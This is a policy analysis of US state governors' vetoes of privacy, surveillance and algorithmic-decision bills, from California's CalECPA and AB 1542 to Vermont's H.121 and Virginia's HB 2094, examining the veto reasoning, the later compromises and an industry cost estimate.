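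The bill that became law was the broadest of the four and had the most votes against it, so support in the Legislature doesn't explain why Brown signed it after vetoing the others. It got 57 votes in the Assembly, only three more than it needed. It required a two-thirds majority because it let defendants ask courts to exclude illegally obtained evidence, which a 1982 ballot measure otherwise restricts.

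Leno kept the notice provision that Brown had called unwise in 2013. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *Bill Analysis* (2015), police must notify the target when they carry out the warrant, sooner than SB 467 would have required. As in SB 467, a court can delay the notice for renewable periods of up to 90 days.

The authors did make concessions on other points:

- The version described in the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *Bill Analysis* (2015) would have made every agency report its requests for data to the attorney general each year. Leno dropped this by June. Techdirt's *CA Legislators Pass Warrant Requirement For Phone Searches* (2015) complained that the cuts gutted the bill's transparency rules, but thought they might persuade Brown to sign.
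- The same early version required police who had no identified target to try to notify everyone whose information they had collected. Under the final law they report to the state Department of Justice, which publishes the reports with personal details removed.
- A flat ban on using illegally obtained evidence became a right to ask a judge to suppress it.
- Police chiefs feared that the bill would end undercover work in which officers pose online as children. The authors rewrote the definition of consent to make clear that police can use messages sent to them.

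The politics had also changed. Conley (2015) gives the ACLU of Northern California's account in *California Leads on Electronic Privacy. Other States Must Follow*. The group's parent organization was one of the bill's sponsors. He attributes the change to Edward Snowden's disclosures about National Security Agency surveillance, which made customers distrust American technology companies, and to the damage to public trust in the police after the events in Ferguson, Missouri. Google, Apple and Facebook backed the bill from the start. Police groups, he writes, negotiated over particular concerns instead of rejecting the idea outright, and the San Diego Police Officers Association endorsed the bill.

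At a hearing in June 2015, the statewide associations of sheriffs, district attorneys and police chiefs argued against SB 178. By the time Brown signed it, all three were neutral, according to the ACLU of Southern California. Some unions, including the state lodge of the Fraternal Order of Police, still opposed it.

The associations' move to neutrality is probably the best explanation for Brown's signature. He had based his second and third vetoes on the needs of investigators, and by October 2015 the main groups representing them had stopped objecting. The concessions helped win those groups over, and *Riley* made a warrant rule look less radical. Hanni Fakoury, an EFF attorney, also told Courthouse News that California had been "trying something new" when it passed the earlier bills, but other states had since adopted similar laws.

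In Cameron's bargaining model, a vetoed bill usually returns weaker. CalECPA was stronger than the bills Brown had vetoed, which suggests that what he would accept had changed. Brown had not promised a replacement in any of his three veto messages, so the law owed more to Leno's persistence than to a commitment from the governor.

### Facial recognition in Massachusetts

Massachusetts governors can return a bill with amendments, which let Governor Charlie Baker, a Republican, settle his dispute with the legislature in three weeks. In December 2020 legislators sent him a bill to license police officers and remove those who abused their position. One section restricted facial recognition, software that identifies people from images of their faces. According to Digital Watch's *Massachusetts bill banning public agencies from using facial recognition*, it barred every public agency except the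 Registry of Motor Vehicles from using the technology. The registry could use it to check the identity of license applicants and to search its database on behalf of police who had a warrant or faced an emergency.

GBH (2020) reported that Baker said he would not sign a bill that in any way banned police from using facial recognition to solve crimes. On December 10 Baker (2020) returned the bill with several amendments, one of which would have removed the limits on facial recognition entirely. He argued that the limits did not account for "the important role it can play in solving crime". His other main objection was to giving a new commission control of police training. "I do not accept the premise that civilians know best how to train police," he wrote, according to The Shoestring (2021).

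Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts told GBH that Baker's examples of useful searches did not make sense, because the bill would have let police keep using the technology in the same kinds of investigation. If so, the examples supported the bill's exceptions better than they supported striking the whole section. If Baker thought a warrant was too much to require for a routine search of license photos, that was a reason to propose an easier standard, but his amendment would have left no standard.

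Legislators gave Baker the easier standard. Police Magazine's *MA Senate Votes to Make Police Reform Bill Less Restrictive* (2020) reported that on December 21 senators agreed to scale back the limits, and Baker signed the bill on December 31. As CommonWealth Beacon describes the law, police must get a court's approval before a search by showing reasonable grounds to believe that it is tied to a criminal investigation or would reduce a risk of harm. They can search without approval in an emergency or to identify a dead person. They must submit written requests to use the registry's, FBI's or State Police's databases, and agencies must report their use of the technology to the state.

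A warrant requires probable cause, so a judge has to weigh the evidence behind the search. Under the enacted rule, a detective with an open case can usually satisfy the judge just by showing that the search is part of that case. The rule still prevents an officer from looking up a neighbor out of curiosity, and the paperwork makes misuse easier to trace, but the rule does little to stop police from running a search in every minor case.

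The compromise also created a 21-member commission to study the subject. The commission released its report in March 2022. Fifteen members endorsed it, four dissented and two did not vote, according to WBUR (2022). The dissenters included Michael O'Keefe, a district attorney. The majority recommended requiring police to get a warrant for a search and limiting facial recognition to felony investigations, with exceptions for emergencies and identifying the dead. A single group in the State Police would handle all searches. The recommendations would also bar police from using the technology to follow people through live video or to read their emotions, and would require prosecutors to tell defendants when police had used it to identify them.

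The commission recommended restoring the warrant requirement that Baker had refused and adding limits that were not in the first bill. In February 2024 a legislative committee approved the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to implement the recommendations of the special commission* (2024). It did not become law that session, and Senator Cynthia Creem refiled the proposal for 2025–2026. The legislature had given up the requirement in less than two weeks, and supporters were still trying to restore it five years later. Baker left office in January 2023, so his opposition cannot explain the later delay.

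### Washington's partial veto

In Washington State, the governor can veto whole sections of an ordinary bill and sign the rest. Governor Jay Inslee used this power in March 2020 on Senate Bill 6280, which regulates the use of facial recognition by state and local agencies. The law requires agencies to publish a report on how they will use the technology and to have a trained person review important decisions based on it. Police generally need a warrant to use it for ongoing surveillance.

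Inslee vetoed only section 10, which would have created a legislative task force to study the technology's dangers and recommend further rules. He cited cost, since the Legislature had not funded the task force in the budget. The veto left every limit on agencies in force, whereas Massachusetts ended up with weaker limits and a commission. For people worried about police surveillance, Washington's outcome was better in the short run, although Massachusetts' commission produced a detailed plan for stronger rules.

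### License plate readers in California

Automated license plate readers are cameras that record the plates of passing cars, along with the time and place. Records kept long enough can show where a driver works, worships or sees a doctor, even if the police don't suspect the driver of anything. California's SB 274, a 2025 bill by Senator Sabrina Cervantes, would have set a default 60-day limit on how long public agencies could keep the data. It would also have restricted how agencies could use and share the data, and required the state Department of Justice to audit agencies at random.

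Newsom vetoed it on October 1, 2025. His message, in the California Senate's file of vetoes, faulted the bill for failing to strike "the delicate balance between protecting individual privacy and ensuring public safety". Brown had made the same kind of objection to SB 1434, but Newsom explained what he meant with three examples:

- In a cold case, investigators may not realize that they need plate data until the 60 days have passed.
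- Limits on sharing could slow the police when a suspect is moving quickly between jurisdictions, for example after a highway shooting.
- The bill allowed police to use the data only to find people or vehicles suspected of involvement in crimes, so they could not use it to look for missing persons.

The missing-persons problem was real, but a short amendment could have fixed it. Newsom could have signed the bill and asked for a correction, as he did that month with the law on labeling AI-generated content. An exception for emergencies might also have resolved the concern about highway shootings.

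Cold cases raise a harder problem, because any limit on keeping data, whether 60 days, one year or five, will eventually erase something an investigator would have wanted. To choose a limit, legislators would need to know how often police solve crimes with data more than 60 days old, and Newsom gave no figures. CalECPA contains a possible compromise. It makes police seal information unrelated to a warrant's purpose, and they can reopen it only if a court finds probable cause or the law requires it. A similar rule for old plate data would preserve it for cold cases while preventing casual searches. Sealing would protect the data from hackers less well than deletion, though, and Newsom had praised Cervantes' aim of keeping information about people's movements out of "the wrong hands".

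Newsom also objected to the cost of the audits, using his standard passage about fiscal pressures. He offered no rule, study or later bill in place of SB 274.

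## Consumer privacy: genetic data, opt-out signals and data sales

Newsom objected to the license plate bill partly because of a gap that one sentence could have closed, and partly because of an effect that any limit on keeping data would have. Vetoes of consumer privacy bills divide similarly. A bill's author can remove a side effect the governor dislikes and try again, which in California has taken about a year. But if the governor dislikes the bill's main rule, a new draft has to drop that rule or face another veto.

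### Genetic tests sold to the public

Senate Bill 980, by State Senator Tom Umberg, applied to companies such as 23andMe that sell DNA tests directly to consumers. Federal health privacy law mainly covers doctors, hospitals and insurers, so it generally does not apply to these companies. The bill would have required them to get a customer's express consent before collecting, using or disclosing genetic data. It would also have let customers have their data deleted and their saliva samples destroyed.

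Newsom vetoed the bill on September 25, 2020. He agreed that genetic data needs strong protection but worried that the consent rules could interfere with laboratories' duty to report COVID-19 test results to local health departments. His worry had some basis, because the standard COVID-19 test looks for the virus's RNA, which is genetic material, in a sample taken from a person. A laboratory unsure whether the bill applied might have waited for the patient's consent before reporting a positive result.

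The risk was probably small, because the bill was aimed at consumer DNA companies. But the bill would have taken effect in January 2021, during a pandemic winter, and legislators would have had almost no time to correct it. That makes this veto easier to defend than one over a flaw that a follow-up bill could have fixed in time.

Newsom told the state's health agencies to work with the Legislature on a version that would not affect testing. Umberg introduced SB 41, and Newsom signed it on October 6, 2021. The new law exempts tests used only to diagnose a specific disease, as long as everyone handling the results treats them as medical information. It kept the consent rules, which require a company to get separate consent to use the data, to keep the sample after the test, and for each transfer to another company. If a customer withdraws consent, the company must destroy the sample within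 30 days. The veto delayed these protections by one year.

SB 41 was tested most severely when 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reminded customers that they could have their data deleted and their samples destroyed. The state also argued that the company could not sell its genetic data without asking customers again, but a bankruptcy judge approved a sale to a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder. The law helped customers who requested deletion or destruction, but the court decided who would hold the DNA records of those who did nothing.

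### Vermont and the right to sue

In May 2024, Vermont's legislature passed H.121, a privacy bill that covered most kinds of personal data across industries. It would have limited companies to collecting data they reasonably needed for the product a customer had requested. It would also have let people see, correct and delete their data, and banned the sale of sensitive data. A separate part, the children's design code, would have required online services to consider minors' safety when designing their products.

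The most contested provision was a private right of action, which lets individuals, not only the government, sue over a violation. Governor Phil Scott, a Republican, vetoed the bill on June 13, 2024. He objected to the private right of action, the children's code, and making Vermont an outlier among the states.

Business groups fear private suits because the damages can far exceed the harm. An Illinois law from 2008 lets people sue for at least $1,000 each if a company collects their fingerprints or face scans without consent, even if they lost nothing. At that rate, a company that wrongly scanned 100,000 customers could owe $100 million. A company facing damages that large may settle even a weak case because it cannot risk losing.

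The argument for private suits is that a few regulators must oversee many companies. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1542 (Ward)* (2026) reports that the state's privacy agency estimated its enforcement division would need one more attorney and one more technology specialist to enforce a ban on selling sensitive data throughout California. A company might therefore reasonably expect to break such a rule without being noticed.

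Vermont legislators had tried to limit the risk of lawsuits under H.121. People could have sued only data brokers (companies that trade in information about people they do not deal with directly) and businesses holding data on large numbers of residents. The right to sue covered only sensitive data and would have expired after two years. Scott acknowledged that the provision was narrow but thought it would still hurt mid-sized employers and frighten small ones. The fear among small businesses was real, but most of them could not have been sued, so it was a reason to explain the bill to them rather than veto it. His point about mid-sized employers was stronger, because a company with many customers does not necessarily have a large legal budget.

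California has since taken a middle course on private lawsuits. *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026. SB 690 cut back private suits under an old wiretapping law. Plaintiffs had been using that law's rules on "pen registers", devices that record the numbers a telephone dials, to sue over website trackers. SB 1119, on companion chatbots, gives a child who suffers "an actual harm", or the child's parent, a right to sue. All the other bills that WilmerHale reviewed leave enforcement to public officials.

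Those two laws suggest that Newsom's main concern is whether the person suing has been hurt. Vermont could have applied the same test to H.121 by limiting suits to people who could prove an injury, which would have removed most of the danger of huge claims over technical violations. It would also have weakened the provision considerably, since people often cannot tell which company leaked or sold the data that a thief or stalker used against them.

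Scott objected that the bill would make Vermont an outlier, and he recommended copying Connecticut's privacy law, as New Hampshire had largely done. A company that sells in several New England states saves money if the rules match, and small companies save the most relative to their size. But the objection depends on what other states have done by the date of the veto. Consumer Reports' *California governor vetoes bill banning the sale of sensitive consumer data* lists four states, including Connecticut, that banned or heavily restricted sales of certain sensitive information in 2026. If Scott had signed the bill, Vermont would now look like an early adopter on that subject.

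Scott's objection to the children's code has held up best. He noted that a federal court had blocked a similar California law as a likely violation of free speech, and he wanted to see how that case ended. Two months later, a federal appeals court upheld the block on the law's requirement that companies assess the risks their products pose to children. California repealed and replaced the law in 2026. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026), the replacement drops those assessments because of the ruling.

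On June 17, 2024, the House voted 128 to 17 to override the veto, but the Senate voted 14 to 15, short of a simple majority and of the two thirds required. The Senate had passed the bill a month earlier, so some senators had either changed their minds or been willing to pass the bill but not to override the governor.

The children's code returned as a standalone bill in 2025, and Scott signed it that June. It takes effect in January 2027 and requires services to set minors' accounts to the most private settings by default. Scott signed it while the California litigation was still pending, so either the new text had reassured him or he had decided the risk of a lawsuit was worth taking.

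The rest of H.121 has had less success. In 2025 the House and Senate considered competing comprehensive privacy bills that differed on private lawsuits and other points, and neither became law that year. Vermont is not on Consumer Reports' September 2026 list of states that restrict sales of sensitive data.

Scott saw the right to sue as a clause that could be removed, and cutting it from the text was easy because the rest of the bill could stand without it. Removing it was much harder politically. Supporters who doubted that the attorney general could police the data industry saw private suits as the core of the bill, because they believed its other duties would not be effectively enforced without them.

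### The opt-out signal

Since 2020 the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) has let people tell a business to stop selling their personal information. But a person who visits two hundred websites may have to find and use two hundred opt-out links. With an opt-out preference signal, the user turns on one setting and the browser automatically sends an opt-out request to every site they visit. California businesses are legally required to honor the request.

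The opt-out signal works only if the browser can send it. Firefox and Brave had the setting in 2024, but Google's Chrome and Apple's Safari, which most people use, did not. Assembly Bill 3048, by Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, would have required browsers and mobile operating systems to include the setting. People could also have used the signal to limit what companies do with their sensitive information (MultiState, 2024).

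The advertising trade association 4As was among the industry groups that asked for a veto. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that supported the bill, cited a Politico report that the Connected Commerce Council had also lobbied against it. Amazon and Google fund the council, and Google would have had to add the setting to its Chrome browser and Android operating system.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He was concerned about placing a requirement on operating system makers, because no major mobile system had an opt-out signal. He added that most browsers either had the option or let users add it with a plug-in. He thought it best if "design questions are first addressed by developers".

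The fact that phones lacked the setting was a weak reason to reject a law requiring it, because such a law is most useful when companies have not acted on their own. It would have been a better reason if the setting were hard to build, but Newsom did not say it was. His point about browsers was accurate as a count of browsers but misleading about how many users benefit. Plug-ins help people who already know the signal exists, and those people need the law least.

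PYMNTS's *Newsom Vetoes California Privacy Bill That Upped Consumer Data Control* also quotes him pointing to SB 362, which he had signed the year before. That law created a single state website where people can ask all data brokers to delete their information. This is a substantial protection, but it applies to brokers, whereas the signal would reach the shops, news sites and other businesses that collect the data. The law also depends on people making a request. Consumer Watchdog found that, before the website existed, fewer than 1% of Californians had used their privacy rights with major brokers such as Acxiom.

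Newsom did not promise a replacement, but Lowenthal tried again with AB 566, which Newsom signed in October 2025. From January 2027, browser makers must include an opt-out signal that users can easily find and turn on. The law does not cover mobile operating systems.

AB 566 left out operating systems, which fully met the most specific objection in the veto message. It did not meet the broader objection, that developers should settle design questions first, because the state still decides that a browser must have a particular feature. If Newsom had held firmly to that principle, he would have vetoed AB 566 too. His signature suggests that he cared less about the principle than about the burden on Apple and Google's phone software, though legislators could not have known this from a veto message that presented the two objections together.

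The concession was large because much of the most revealing data, including a phone's location, comes from apps, and a browser's signal does not cover what an app sends by itself. People who use an app will still have to opt out within it. In 2026 Newsom signed a narrower law on operating systems, AB 2561, which Frankfurt Kurnit summarizes as a ban on overriding a user's privacy settings without consent. The law does not require phones to offer a new privacy choice.

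### A ban on selling sensitive data

All of these California laws leave the decision to the individual. Assembly Bill 1542, by Assemblymember Chris Ward of San Diego, would instead have barred businesses entirely from selling sensitive personal information to third parties or sharing it with them.

California's definition of sensitive information includes Social Security numbers, account passwords, precise location, race, immigration status, religion, union membership, the contents of messages, genetic data, and information about health or sex life. It also covers biometric data, such as a face scan, when a company uses it to identify someone. Under current law, a business may sell any of this information until the person tells it to stop.

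The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1542 (Ward)* (2026) gives examples of the data companies collect. Fitness companies gave themselves permission to record customers' weight and pregnancy status. Nissan's privacy policy allowed it to sell information about drivers' sexual activity. In 2025, hackers claimed to have stolen location records from Gravy Analytics, whose subsidiary had sold such data to the federal government. Ward told the committee that federal agencies, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement, had bought location data to find and detain people without the usual legal safeguards.

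The state's privacy regulator supported the bill. In *Legislative Update and Authorization of Agency Positions on Pending Legislation*, Mahoney (2026) recommended that the agency's board take that position. She cited Federal Trade Commission cases against four companies over location data that revealed visits to clinics and places of worship. She wrote that a ban would protect everyone automatically, including people who never learn that they have a right to object.

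The Senate passed the bill by 31 to 4 and the Assembly gave final approval by 44 to 19, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1542* (2026). The Assembly vote was ten short of what an override needs. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 27, 2026. He called it a "categorical ban" and "a step too far", as quoted in Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

The phrase resembles "categorical prohibition", which a business coalition opposing the bill used in CalChamber's *AB 1542 (Ward) Sensitive Personal Information* (2026), a letter to senators and the governor's office. The coalition warned that the bill could stop a carmaker from transmitting a vehicle's location after a crash, even if the driver would have agreed. It also predicted problems for fraud detection, disaster relief and medical research.

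Most of these warnings look exaggerated compared with the bill's text. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explains that "sharing" in the CCPA means passing on data for advertising based on a person's activity across different businesses. Selling means disclosing data in exchange for money or something else of value. A carmaker that tells an ambulance where to go does neither. Companies could still have given data to contractors for ordinary tasks such as storage. After the committee hearing, Ward added a reference to existing rules under which a disclosure directed by the customer is not a sale.

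The ban was also less categorical than either side made it sound, because Ward placed it in a section of the CCPA that does not apply to sensitive data "collected or processed without the purpose of inferring characteristics about a consumer". It would often not cover a merchant checking a driver's license number for fraud. It also might not cover some sellers of raw location records, who could argue that they left any inferring to their customers.

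The coalition's argument about advertising was stronger. A clothing store that buys an online ad may hire an outside company to estimate from phone locations how many people who saw the ad then came in. The bill would probably have ended that service, since the outside company would often count as a third party. The store would have had to rely on figures from the platform that sold it the ad.

The Network Advertising Initiative's *AB 1542* (2026), a letter asking Newsom for a veto, made the related argument that a ban on sales would hurt the largest platforms less than their smaller rivals, because the platforms hold enough data of their own to target ads without buying any. This is a real drawback of the bill, and supporters had no good answer to it beyond the view that some data is too dangerous to trade. The group's evidence for the benefits of health advertising was weaker. It cited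 a randomized trial in which tailored ads led people to look for more health information, but this does not show that advertisers need to buy anyone's medical details.

### Consent or a ban

Both letters proposed requiring opt-in consent instead, so that a business could sell sensitive data only if the person had agreed beforehand. The Network Advertising Initiative conceded that California "lags behind" most states with comprehensive privacy laws, which already require such consent. Newsom's veto left the state with the weakest of the three options under discussion, because Californians still have to find out about a sale and object to it.

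An opt-in rule would not have satisfied the coalition behind AB 1542, which included the Electronic Frontier Foundation and several unions. In a letter that the Senate committee quotes, it argued that consent forms rarely explain who will receive the data, and that people often have to agree to use a product. People see so many requests that they stop reading them, and nobody can get the data back once a company has sold it.

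CalChamber answered that many people already manage location permissions on their phones without difficulty. This is a fair example of consent working, because the question is short and appears when an app wants the data. But the permission usually concerns whether a navigation app can see the user's location, and the user learns little from it about a broker who buys the data after several resales. To address the coalition's complaints, a consent rule would have to require companies to name the buyers and to let people refuse without losing the service.

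After the veto, Matt Schwartz of Consumer Reports, which co-sponsored the bill, called the decision "a gift to data brokers, scammers, and spammy marketers". He noted that several other states had stopped the practice. Maryland's law is the most direct precedent. According to the Senate committee, it bans all sales of sensitive data and lets companies collect such data only when strictly necessary for a product the customer requested. AB 1542 did not go that far. If a ban causes the harm that California's businesses predicted, that harm should be visible in Maryland, but neither letter included evidence from there.

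On the day of the veto, Newsom signed AB 883, which makes data brokers check for deletion requests every 30 days instead of every 45 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues legislative update 9.27.2026*, 2026). The law strengthens the rights of people who ask for deletion, which fits his record of signing bills that make it easier to object while resisting changes to the basic structure of privacy law. In 2024 he vetoed AB 1949, which would have required consent before a company sold or shared a minor's data. Newsom (2024), in *AB 1949 Veto Message*, objected that it would "fundamentally alter the structure of the CCPA" by making businesses distinguish children from adults when they collected data. He vetoed AB 1542 even though it avoided that problem by treating all ages alike.

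Ward can't resolve this objection the way Umberg resolved the one about COVID-19 tests, because an exemption for disaster relief or medical research would narrow the ban but still leave a ban. He could limit it to one kind of data, such as precise location, as he had already proposed in a separate bill, AB 322. The phrase "categorical ban" in Newsom's message could mean that he objected to any ban of this kind, including one on location data alone, or that he objected to the range of data covered.

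Ward could instead accept an opt-in rule. Newsom has already signed SB 41, which requires consent each time a genetic testing company passes on a customer's data, and a new bill could extend that rule to location and health records. This would protect people who ignore privacy settings far better than present law does, but it would give up the principle that some data should not be for sale. Industry support is also uncertain. CalChamber recommended the idea to senators but said it was "still evaluating whether this would resolve concerns".

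Any new bill will probably go to Newsom's successor, because the Legislature finished its regular session on August 31 and Newsom's term ends in January 2027. Consumer Reports said it looks forward to working with state policymakers on stronger privacy standards next session, but did not say whether it would ask for a ban again.

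## AI in hiring, lending and management: Virginia and California

Some bills regulate software that uses personal data to judge people, for example by rejecting a job or loan application. In 2025 Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed one such bill, saying it would burden business too heavily, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed one on the automated management of workers. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed a similar bill in 2024 despite his doubts.

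### What Virginia's bill covered

House Bill 2094, by Delegate Michelle Maldonado, dealt with "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful treatment by an AI system that disadvantages people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. The final text, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), applied to "consequential decisions", which are those with a significant effect on whether someone gets a job, a loan, a home, insurance, education, health care, legal services or parole.

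An AI system counted as high-risk if its maker specifically intended it to make such a decision by itself or to be a "substantial factor" in one. But a factor was substantial only if it was the "principal basis" for the decision, which the bill defined as the use of the system's output without human review or "meaningful consideration by a human". WilmerHale's *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor's Signature in Virginia* (2025) identified this test as a notable difference from Colorado's law.

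The bill would have covered an employer's software that scores 1,000 applicants and automatically rejects the lowest 800. It probably would not have covered the same software if a recruiter seriously considered each score before rejecting anyone. If the recruiter only glanced at the list and clicked "approve", lawyers could have argued either way, because the definition does not make clear whether a careless human review is enough to exempt a system.

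The bill had other gaps. It did not apply to government bodies, which include parole boards, so its mention of parole had little effect. It protected "consumers", a term that excluded anyone acting "in a commercial or employment context". Job applicants presumably still counted, because the bill listed access to employment, but an employee whom software had marked for dismissal probably did not. Banks and mortgage lenders satisfied the bill automatically if a regulator's published guidance already covered their use of high-risk AI. Most insurers were exempt on similar grounds, as were many uses of AI in health care.

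### Duties and enforcement

Developers and deployers (the businesses that use a system to make decisions) would have had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A developer would have had to give its customers documents explaining the system's purpose and limits, and how the developer had tested it and addressed bias. A deployer would have needed a risk management policy, and would have had to complete an impact assessment before first using the system and again before any significant update.

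Deployers would also have had to tell people that they were dealing with an AI system and how it would assess them. A person turned down because of data they had not supplied themselves could have learned the main reasons, corrected errors and appealed, with a human reviewing the appeal where practical. This was probably the most useful part of the bill for individuals, because someone rejected when a database confuses them with another person usually has no way to find out.

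Only the attorney general could have enforced the law, which would have taken effect on July 1, 2026. The penalty would have been up to $1,000 for each violation, or between $1,000 and $10,000 for a willful one. A company that found its own violation could have escaped liability by fixing it within 45 days, reporting the fix and showing that it had mitigated any harm. The state expected to need two more lawyers and one investigator to enforce the law, at a cost of $425,475 a year.

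The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a consumer group, welcomed the veto. EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) said loopholes would have made the bill "almost meaningless in practice". The Transparency Coalition thought the bill's disclosure rules were a good foundation for later laws, according to Andrews's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill*.

### Youngkin's reasons

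Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill on March 24, 2025. In his veto message, he argued that it would harm job creation and investment, "stifling the AI industry as it is taking off" (Governor of Virginia, *Governor's Veto*, 2025). He mentioned the startups and technology jobs Virginia had gained under his administration, but did not estimate how many the state would lose under the bill.

The bill might have led some companies to stop offering hiring software in Virginia. They would have had less reason to move out of the state, because the bill, like SB 1047, covered all developers doing business in the state, wherever their offices were.

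Youngkin's point about small firms was stronger. He wrote that the bill put an "especially onerous burden" on firms without large legal departments, and the law firm Davis Polk confirms that the bill had no exemption for small businesses. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) made the same complaint in a letter urging a veto, and noted that Virginia's consumer privacy law does give small businesses relief. The Chamber added that 98% of small businesses use tools that are in some way AI-enabled, but the bill would have affected far fewer, because it excluded spreadsheets, spell-checkers, spam filters and anything else that does not make consequential decisions.

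An amendment could have dealt with the problem by excusing small firms from the heaviest duties, as Colorado's 2024 law did for many deployers with fewer than 50 employees. Andrews points out that Youngkin could have returned the bill with amendments instead of vetoing it. He did not try, which suggests that an exemption for small firms would not have won his signature.

He also called the framework too "rigid" for a fast-moving industry. Davis Polk noted that Newsom had made a similar argument against SB 1047. But HB 2094 would have presumed that a company complied with many of its requirements if it followed the latest version of the AI risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or another recognized standard. The easiest way to comply would therefore have changed as those standards did. The bill's definitions and lists of required documents were more rigid,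 because legislators would have had to amend the law to change them.

Finally, Youngkin argued that existing law was enough. He cited laws on discrimination, privacy, data use and libel, along with his own Executive Order 30 of 2024. The order sets standards for AI that state agencies use, including AI they buy from outside companies, according to National Law Review's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Artificial Intelligence Bill HB 2094* (2025). It doesn't regulate how private employers screen applicants or landlords screen tenants. HB 2094 excluded government agencies, which are almost all the order covers, so the order was no substitute for the bill.

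Discrimination law is a better answer because it applies to a biased decision whether a person or a computer made it, and HB 2094 would not have made any new kind of discrimination illegal. But applicants have to suspect discrimination before they can complain about it, and someone rejected by software rarely knows how it scored the other applicants. The bill would have required companies to look for bias and explain their decisions, which would have made the existing law easier to use.

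### Where the $30 million figure came from

Accounts of the veto often mention a compliance cost of nearly $30 million, but Youngkin's message doesn't include that figure. National Law Review's *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) gives it without a source while summarizing the message, so a reader could easily mistake it for the governor's figure. The other National Law Review article attributes it to unnamed "industry analysts".

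The only industry analysis that matches the description has a figure ten times as large. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, estimated in February 2025 that the bill would cost Virginia's AI companies $290 million, according to CIO Dive. Its head, Adam Kovacevich, repeated the number in a Cardinal News opinion article, *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (2025), and added that each model update would bring further costs. The smaller figure may be the result of a misplaced decimal point, though nobody has shown this.

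The group set out its method that same month in a letter about a similar bill in Maryland, Chamber of Progress' *Please oppose SB 936 and protect AI innovation in Maryland* (2025). It started with the estimated size of the American AI market, $66.2 billion. Maryland accounted for 2.5% of the country's online searches for AI, so the group assigned it 2.5% of the market. It then assumed that compliance would cost 17.22% of that amount:

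$66.2 billion × 2.5% × 17.22% ≈ $285 million.

Kovacevich valued Virginia's AI sector at $1.71 billion, and 17.22% of that is $294 million. The group almost certainly used the same method for both states.

The method has serious problems. The 17.22% comes from a study, prepared for the European Commission, of what the EU's AI Act would cost, and that law's requirements differ from HB 2094's. In the study, the percentage was a share of the cost of building an AI system, but the Chamber of Progress applied it to the value of a whole market. It also treated every AI product as high-risk, including the many that HB 2094 exempted. If high-risk systems made up a tenth of the market, the same arithmetic would give $29 million. That matches the smaller figure, but there is no sign that anyone calculated that figure this way.

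Searches are a poor guide to who would pay because they show where people are curious about AI, not where companies build it or use it to make decisions. The estimate doesn't separate developers' costs from deployers' costs, and it covers no fixed period. According to the Maryland letter, the full cost recurs whenever "all models update". But under HB 2094, a deployer would have had to repeat its impact assessment only for a significant update, and one assessment could have covered several comparable systems.

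The Virginia Institute for Public Policy (2025), another opponent, gave different figures, warning that small businesses could pay between $10,000 and $500,000 a year and large corporations more than $10 million. At $10 million each, 29 large corporations alone would spend the whole $290 million, and three would spend $30 million.

Complying with the bill could still have been expensive. A small lender that bought scoring software would have had to write a policy, assess the software and set up an appeals process, and it might well have hired a lawyer to do so. But there was no sound estimate of the total cost. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the bill, complained in *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094* that no state agency had studied its wider effect on Virginia's businesses. Youngkin did not order a study, although this complaint was a good reason for one.

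### Virginia after the veto

The Senate passed HB 2094 by 21 to 19, and the House gave final approval by 52 to 46, according to VPAP's *HB2094* (2025). With 98 delegates voting, an override would have taken 66 votes in the House, 14 more than the bill had received. The House sustained the veto on April 2, 2025.

Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, succeeded Youngkin in January 2026, but Virginia still did not pass a replacement for the bill he had vetoed. House Bill 999 would have made it illegal to rely on an automated system that discriminates in areas covered by the state's human rights, credit and housing laws. It failed in the House on February 18, 2026, according to LegiList's *HB 999* (2026). Kovacevich had urged Virginia to strengthen its civil rights laws instead of regulating AI separately, and HB 999 took roughly that approach.

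One obstacle was President Trump's threat in December 2025 to withhold broadband grants from states with "onerous" AI laws, which put more than $800 million at risk for Virginia. Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026) reports that the threat appeared to have stalled several bills, including one on the use of AI to evaluate insurance claims. Spanberger's office told WHRO (2026) that it was working with the bills' sponsors to account for the risk to broadband money. It also wanted AI bills to fit her goal of making Virginia the best state for business, a concern similar to Youngkin's.

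Legislators ordered studies instead. An act in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs a commission to study independent verification organizations for AI, like those California's SB 813 provides for. The legislature's audit commission, JLARC, also examined which uses of AI outside government might need regulation. Kutner's *Delegate* (2026) reports that JLARC made its recommendations on October 13, 2026, and that Delegate Cliff Hayes predicted Virginia would regulate AI in 2027.

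Spanberger has set up an AI task force of her own. In September 2026 she asked Congress for a national framework and called its inaction "absolute negligence", according to *Virginia Governor Spanberger Urges Congress to Set National AI Guardrails* (2026). In November she and leading Democrats announced a 2027 agenda that includes tougher AI oversight (Schmidt and Heckt, 2026, *Spanberger, Va. Democrats pitch medical debt relief, data center limits for 2027*).

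EPIC preferred no law to a weak one, which made sense if a stronger bill was likely to follow. As of December 2026, no stronger bill had become law. If Youngkin had signed HB 2094, people denied an apartment by software would have had a right to an explanation since July 2026.

### California's SB 7

Senate Bill 7, by Senator McNerney, covered people who already had a job, which Virginia's bill did not. It would have required employers to tell workers when they used automated systems to manage them. It would also have barred employers from relying on software alone to discipline or fire someone, or to cut off a gig worker's account, and let workers ask for the data behind such a decision.

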